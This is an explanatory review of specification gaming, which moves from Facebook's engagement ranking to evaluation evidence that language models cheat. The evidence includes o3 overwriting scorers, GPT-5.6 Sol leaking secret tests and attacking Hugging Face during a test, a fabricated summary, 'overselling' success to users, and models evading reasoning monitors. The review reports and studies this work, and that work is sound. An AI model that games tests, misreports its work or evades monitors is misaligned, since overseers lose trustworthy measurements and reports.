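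Whether the Facebook case counts as specification gaming depends partly on the date. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform was too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. If he is right, the anger and misinformation were unintended at first, which fits the definition. By April 2020, managers had read the warnings and seen a fix work. Where they kept the old formula after that, they knew it was causing harm, and the case fits better in Grey and Segerie's category of companies that accept risks for profit.

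The two explanations differ on whether a company will adopt a better measure once somebody finds one. It should if the original measure was simply wrong, but if incentives are the problem, it will leave the better one unused unless it loses nothing by switching. Facebook's record is mixed. It adopted the fix for civic and health topics and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, but held back elsewhere. In August 2021 it began to put less weight on likely comments and shares for political content, because it had concluded that the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for that content.

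Li and Gao argue that a platform has commercial reasons to give up some engagement for accuracy, because unreliable content can drive away advertisers and users and attract regulators. Their gate supposedly doesn't reduce engagement, which X could check on its own traffic. If X found that the gate did reduce engagement and rejected it for that reason, this would support the incentives explanation. If X found no reduction and still rejected the gate, a desire for engagement could not be the reason.

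## Cheating on tests by recent language models

Someone might object that the website-clicks example is out of date. A modern language model can explain why a news site should not print lies. On this view, the owner no longer needs to mention accuracy, because the model can infer that the owner wants it.

The objection holds only if the model can tell what its owner intends and also acts on it. A model can know what its owner intends without acting on it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if the model could have explained what was wrong with that behaviour. Evaluators have gathered evidence on both points by giving models tests, mostly in programming and computer security, and looking for runs in which the model cheated.

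### What o3 did and what it answered

The organisation METR tests AI models independently of their developers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by several models, mainly OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with code that always reported a perfect score.

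Older programs also interfered with their measures, but they had no general knowledge of what people wanted. By contrast, o3 could often recognise that its cheating was not what the user intended. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for one of these tasks followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended.

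A model's answer afterwards is limited evidence, because the model might recognise cheating when asked without having considered it while working. METR therefore also looked at o3's written reasoning. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 responses most likely to involve cheating and 10 random ones. In the flagged cases, the reasoning described the cheating in much the same terms as the final output, so at least in these cases the plan to cheat was explicit before o3 carried it out.

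o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. If access to the scorer matters, an AI agent that runs a website and can read the click-counting code is a greater risk than one that only submits articles.

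People who took the same tests for comparison earned more money for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The people could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did.

### Telling the model not to cheat

If a model can identify what the user wants but does something else, a reminder might help. METR tried four added instructions on one programming task, running o3 20 times with each and counting how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. The table gives the results, with the instructions shortened, as reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

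| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, 70 per cent is 14 runs and 80 per cent is 16, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The results rule out a large effect on this task. But o3 usually cheated on it even without a warning, and a warning might work better where cheating is less common. METR also acknowledges that o3 could probably tell that the Alzheimer's story was contrived.

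Instructions can have a larger effect, as a broader set of experiments showed. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) had shown that reasoning models told to beat a chess engine would game the task, but they used a single toy setting. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. Telling each model not to use the particular exploit available in each setting lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low.

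The instruction almost eliminated cheating in a setting where a model had to record confirmed sales and could reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. It made much less difference in programming tasks where one of the automatic tests required a wrong answer.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use, because a user would rarely know every possible exploit in advance. The website's owner can at least name the obvious one, publishing false stories, but El and Zou's experiment showed that naming it may not be enough once training rewards popular posts.

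### Ratings and a missing article

Two of the eight settings resemble the website more closely than ordinary programming tests do. In the customer service setting, the model has to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Another language model plays either a satisfied customer or a belligerent one. The model can raise its average rating by withholding the link from belligerent customers, so the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for them than for satisfied customers. Leaving out these links gives the company a misleading picture of its service, though no customer receives false information.

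In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete several tasks described in text files and save the answers, but one file, which should contain an article to summarise, is empty. A checking program requires an answer to every task but checks only the format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw that the file was empty, read the checking program, and made up a summary of the missing article.

The fabrication did not require training on audience reactions. The score rewarded having something to submit, and the model had nothing true to submit, much like a news site with a daily quota on a day without news. An instruction to skip impossible tasks reduced such fabrication to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, where the rate was 7 per cent. The site's owner could similarly let the software publish nothing.

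Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. Some settings were deliberately artificial so that weaker models could also find the exploit. The rates do not estimate how often such gaming happens in real use.

### Rates from two government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old test records. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. NIST's *Background* to the work explains that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood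 the rules. Cheating makes the test result wrong whether or not the model understood them.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. In one test, models were told to attack a server through a specific security flaw, but the scorer checked only the effect on the server. GPT-4o took the server offline by overwhelming it with data, without using the flaw. Models cheated successfully in this way in at least 4.8 per cent of the records for this test. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by methods such as removing a check that the program was failing.

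Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. In a set of security puzzles whose answer is a secret string, all 14 models guessed the string without solving the puzzle on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts. None of the guesses were right. The number of successful cheats therefore depends as much on how well the evaluator built the test as on the model.

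*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts attempts to cheat on security tasks with explicit limits on what the model may do. An automated monitor read the record of each run and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, from 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) to 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

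| Tests | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, o3 | Cheating that reviewers found | 0.7% of runs |
| METR, one programming task, o3 | A plan to cheat in the first response | 80% of runs |
| CAISI, software repair, five models | Passing by gaming the automatic tests | At least 0.2% of records |
| CAISI, server attacks, several models | Passing without the intended flaw | At least 4.8% of records |
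| AISI, security tasks, five models | Attempts that the monitor detected | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |

These figures measure different things on different tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether language models cheat more than they used to, and no single number describes how often they cheat.

AISI's results also cast some doubt on the claim that models know what evaluators want. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, while others may only show that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of its own.

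But AISI also saw cases where a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action. These cases are the clearest evidence against the objection, because the recognition came before the act and didn't prevent it.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it hard to measure a model's ability. METR summarises ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

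| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can matter. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly twice and cheating five times. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent, which suggests a time horizon below 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is three in five, or 60 per cent, and if cheating counts as success, it is 80 per cent. Both of these rates suggest a horizon above 20 hours.

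If the model had cheated in all ten attempts, excluding them would have removed the task from the data. This happened with several of METR's long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation, because it is far longer than any task in the set.

When a model cheats on a task, that run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting all such runs as failures assumes it never could have, while counting them all as successes assumes it always could have. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this.

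METR observed a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

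### Signs of a decline

Some newer models cheat less on their developers' tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Both models received tasks they could not complete honestly, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Task and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
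|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming problems, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, no instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four conditions, and Anthropic's instruction not to cheat had more effect on it. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. Even with the instruction, Mythos Preview cheated on one in five of the programming problems.

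OpenAI reports a steeper fall. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond what a task permits when the task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

Outside tests of Astra were less reassuring, and they show that the zero in OpenAI's test does not carry over to every test of the same kind. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, says that AISI still saw the model take actions outside its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, had mixed results, though Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

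A lower measured rate may also mean either that a model cheats less or that it cheats in ways evaluators miss. After testing Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the decline is false. Evaluators can detect many forbidden actions from the record of what a model did, without reading its reasoning.

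Cheating does not consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. Rogero lists two benchmarks on which more capable models generally cheated more and a third on which they cheated less. On each of the first two, one developer's models were an exception. AISI found no clear relationship and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability.

### Rewarding cheating in training

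A model that can recognise cheating may still cheat because of how it was trained. METR suspects that its tests resemble the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores more than the conversations in which they train models to follow people's wishes. A model could learn to seek high scores in those tasks and to be helpful in conversations.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. The training had included mathematics and programming problems, so the larger rise in programming fits METR's explanation. Part of the rise may instead reflect greater ability, since some of the models could not get far enough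 in complicated tasks to cheat before the training.

In a more direct test recounted by Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 additional training that changed its beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward. They then examined what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training progressed. This bears on the objection because the researchers had taught the model what people wanted.

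Learning to cheat may also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. A 2024 Anthropic study showed that rewarding milder forms of gaming can lead to more serious ones. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that after a model learned to cheat in training, its rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research rose drastically. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved.

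Anthropic reduced this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. If a model earns a high reward by cheating on a programming task after its developer has forbidden it, training strengthens both the cheating and the disregard for instructions. When the prompt permits cheating, the model can earn the same reward for the same action without disregarding its instructions.

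METR put warnings in the prompt of a finished model, hoping to change what it did next, whereas Anthropic put permission in the prompt during training to affect what the model learned from being rewarded. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why Anthropic's method works and that later research has found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it only alongside other protections.

If the website's owner told the model during training that it may invent stories, the model would still receive more reward for stories that people click on, so clicks would be no better a measure. But the model would be less likely to also learn to deceive the owner about other matters, such as where a quotation came from. The owner would have to withdraw the permission before publishing anything, then check whether the model stopped inventing stories.

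METR warns that punishing each detected case of cheating rewards cheating that the monitor cannot detect, and recommends fixing the scoring function whenever someone finds an exploit. Fixing a programming test may take a few lines of code, but a site owner who wants to fix a metric based on clicks has to find some way to measure accuracy.

### From test scores to false stories

A model that cheats on a programming test and a model that invents a news story for clicks both exploit a score that omits something the owner wants. But a programming test usually gives a definite pass or fail, and a successful exploit can guarantee a perfect score. A false story only makes more clicks likely, so the link between falsehood and reward is weaker and harder for a model to learn.

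A model that replaces a scorer can see from the code what it has done, but a model that writes about this morning's events may have no way to tell whether a claim is true. It could still recognise that it made up a quotation, and knowing that the owner dislikes lies would help only with the quotation.

Cheating on a test mostly misleads developers and evaluators, who can inspect the code and run the test again. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as fairly easy to spot, partly because the programs usually failed in obvious ways. By contrast, a false article looks like a true one, and its readers cannot examine the system that produced it. But developers train models specifically to be honest with the people they talk to, so a model might be less willing to deceive readers than to fool an automatic scorer.

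Some evidence suggests that this protection is incomplete. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using AI to write software and found high rates of "overselling", in which the model lied to users about whether it had succeeded. These lies were about the model's own work rather than the news.

Rewards can also unintentionally change what a model writes about. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but it also gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero, the models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI used their output to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. Nobody was harmed, but the same process would reinforce any feature of a text that raises its score, including sensational claims.

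How far the coding results apply to the website depends on whether the owner trains the model on clicks. If the owner only asks an existing model for more traffic, any fabrication would have to carry over from its earlier training, and the increase in gaming outside programming was fairly small. Training on clicks can reward false stories directly, so whether cheating at programming carries over matters less, and the experiments on audience approval are more relevant.
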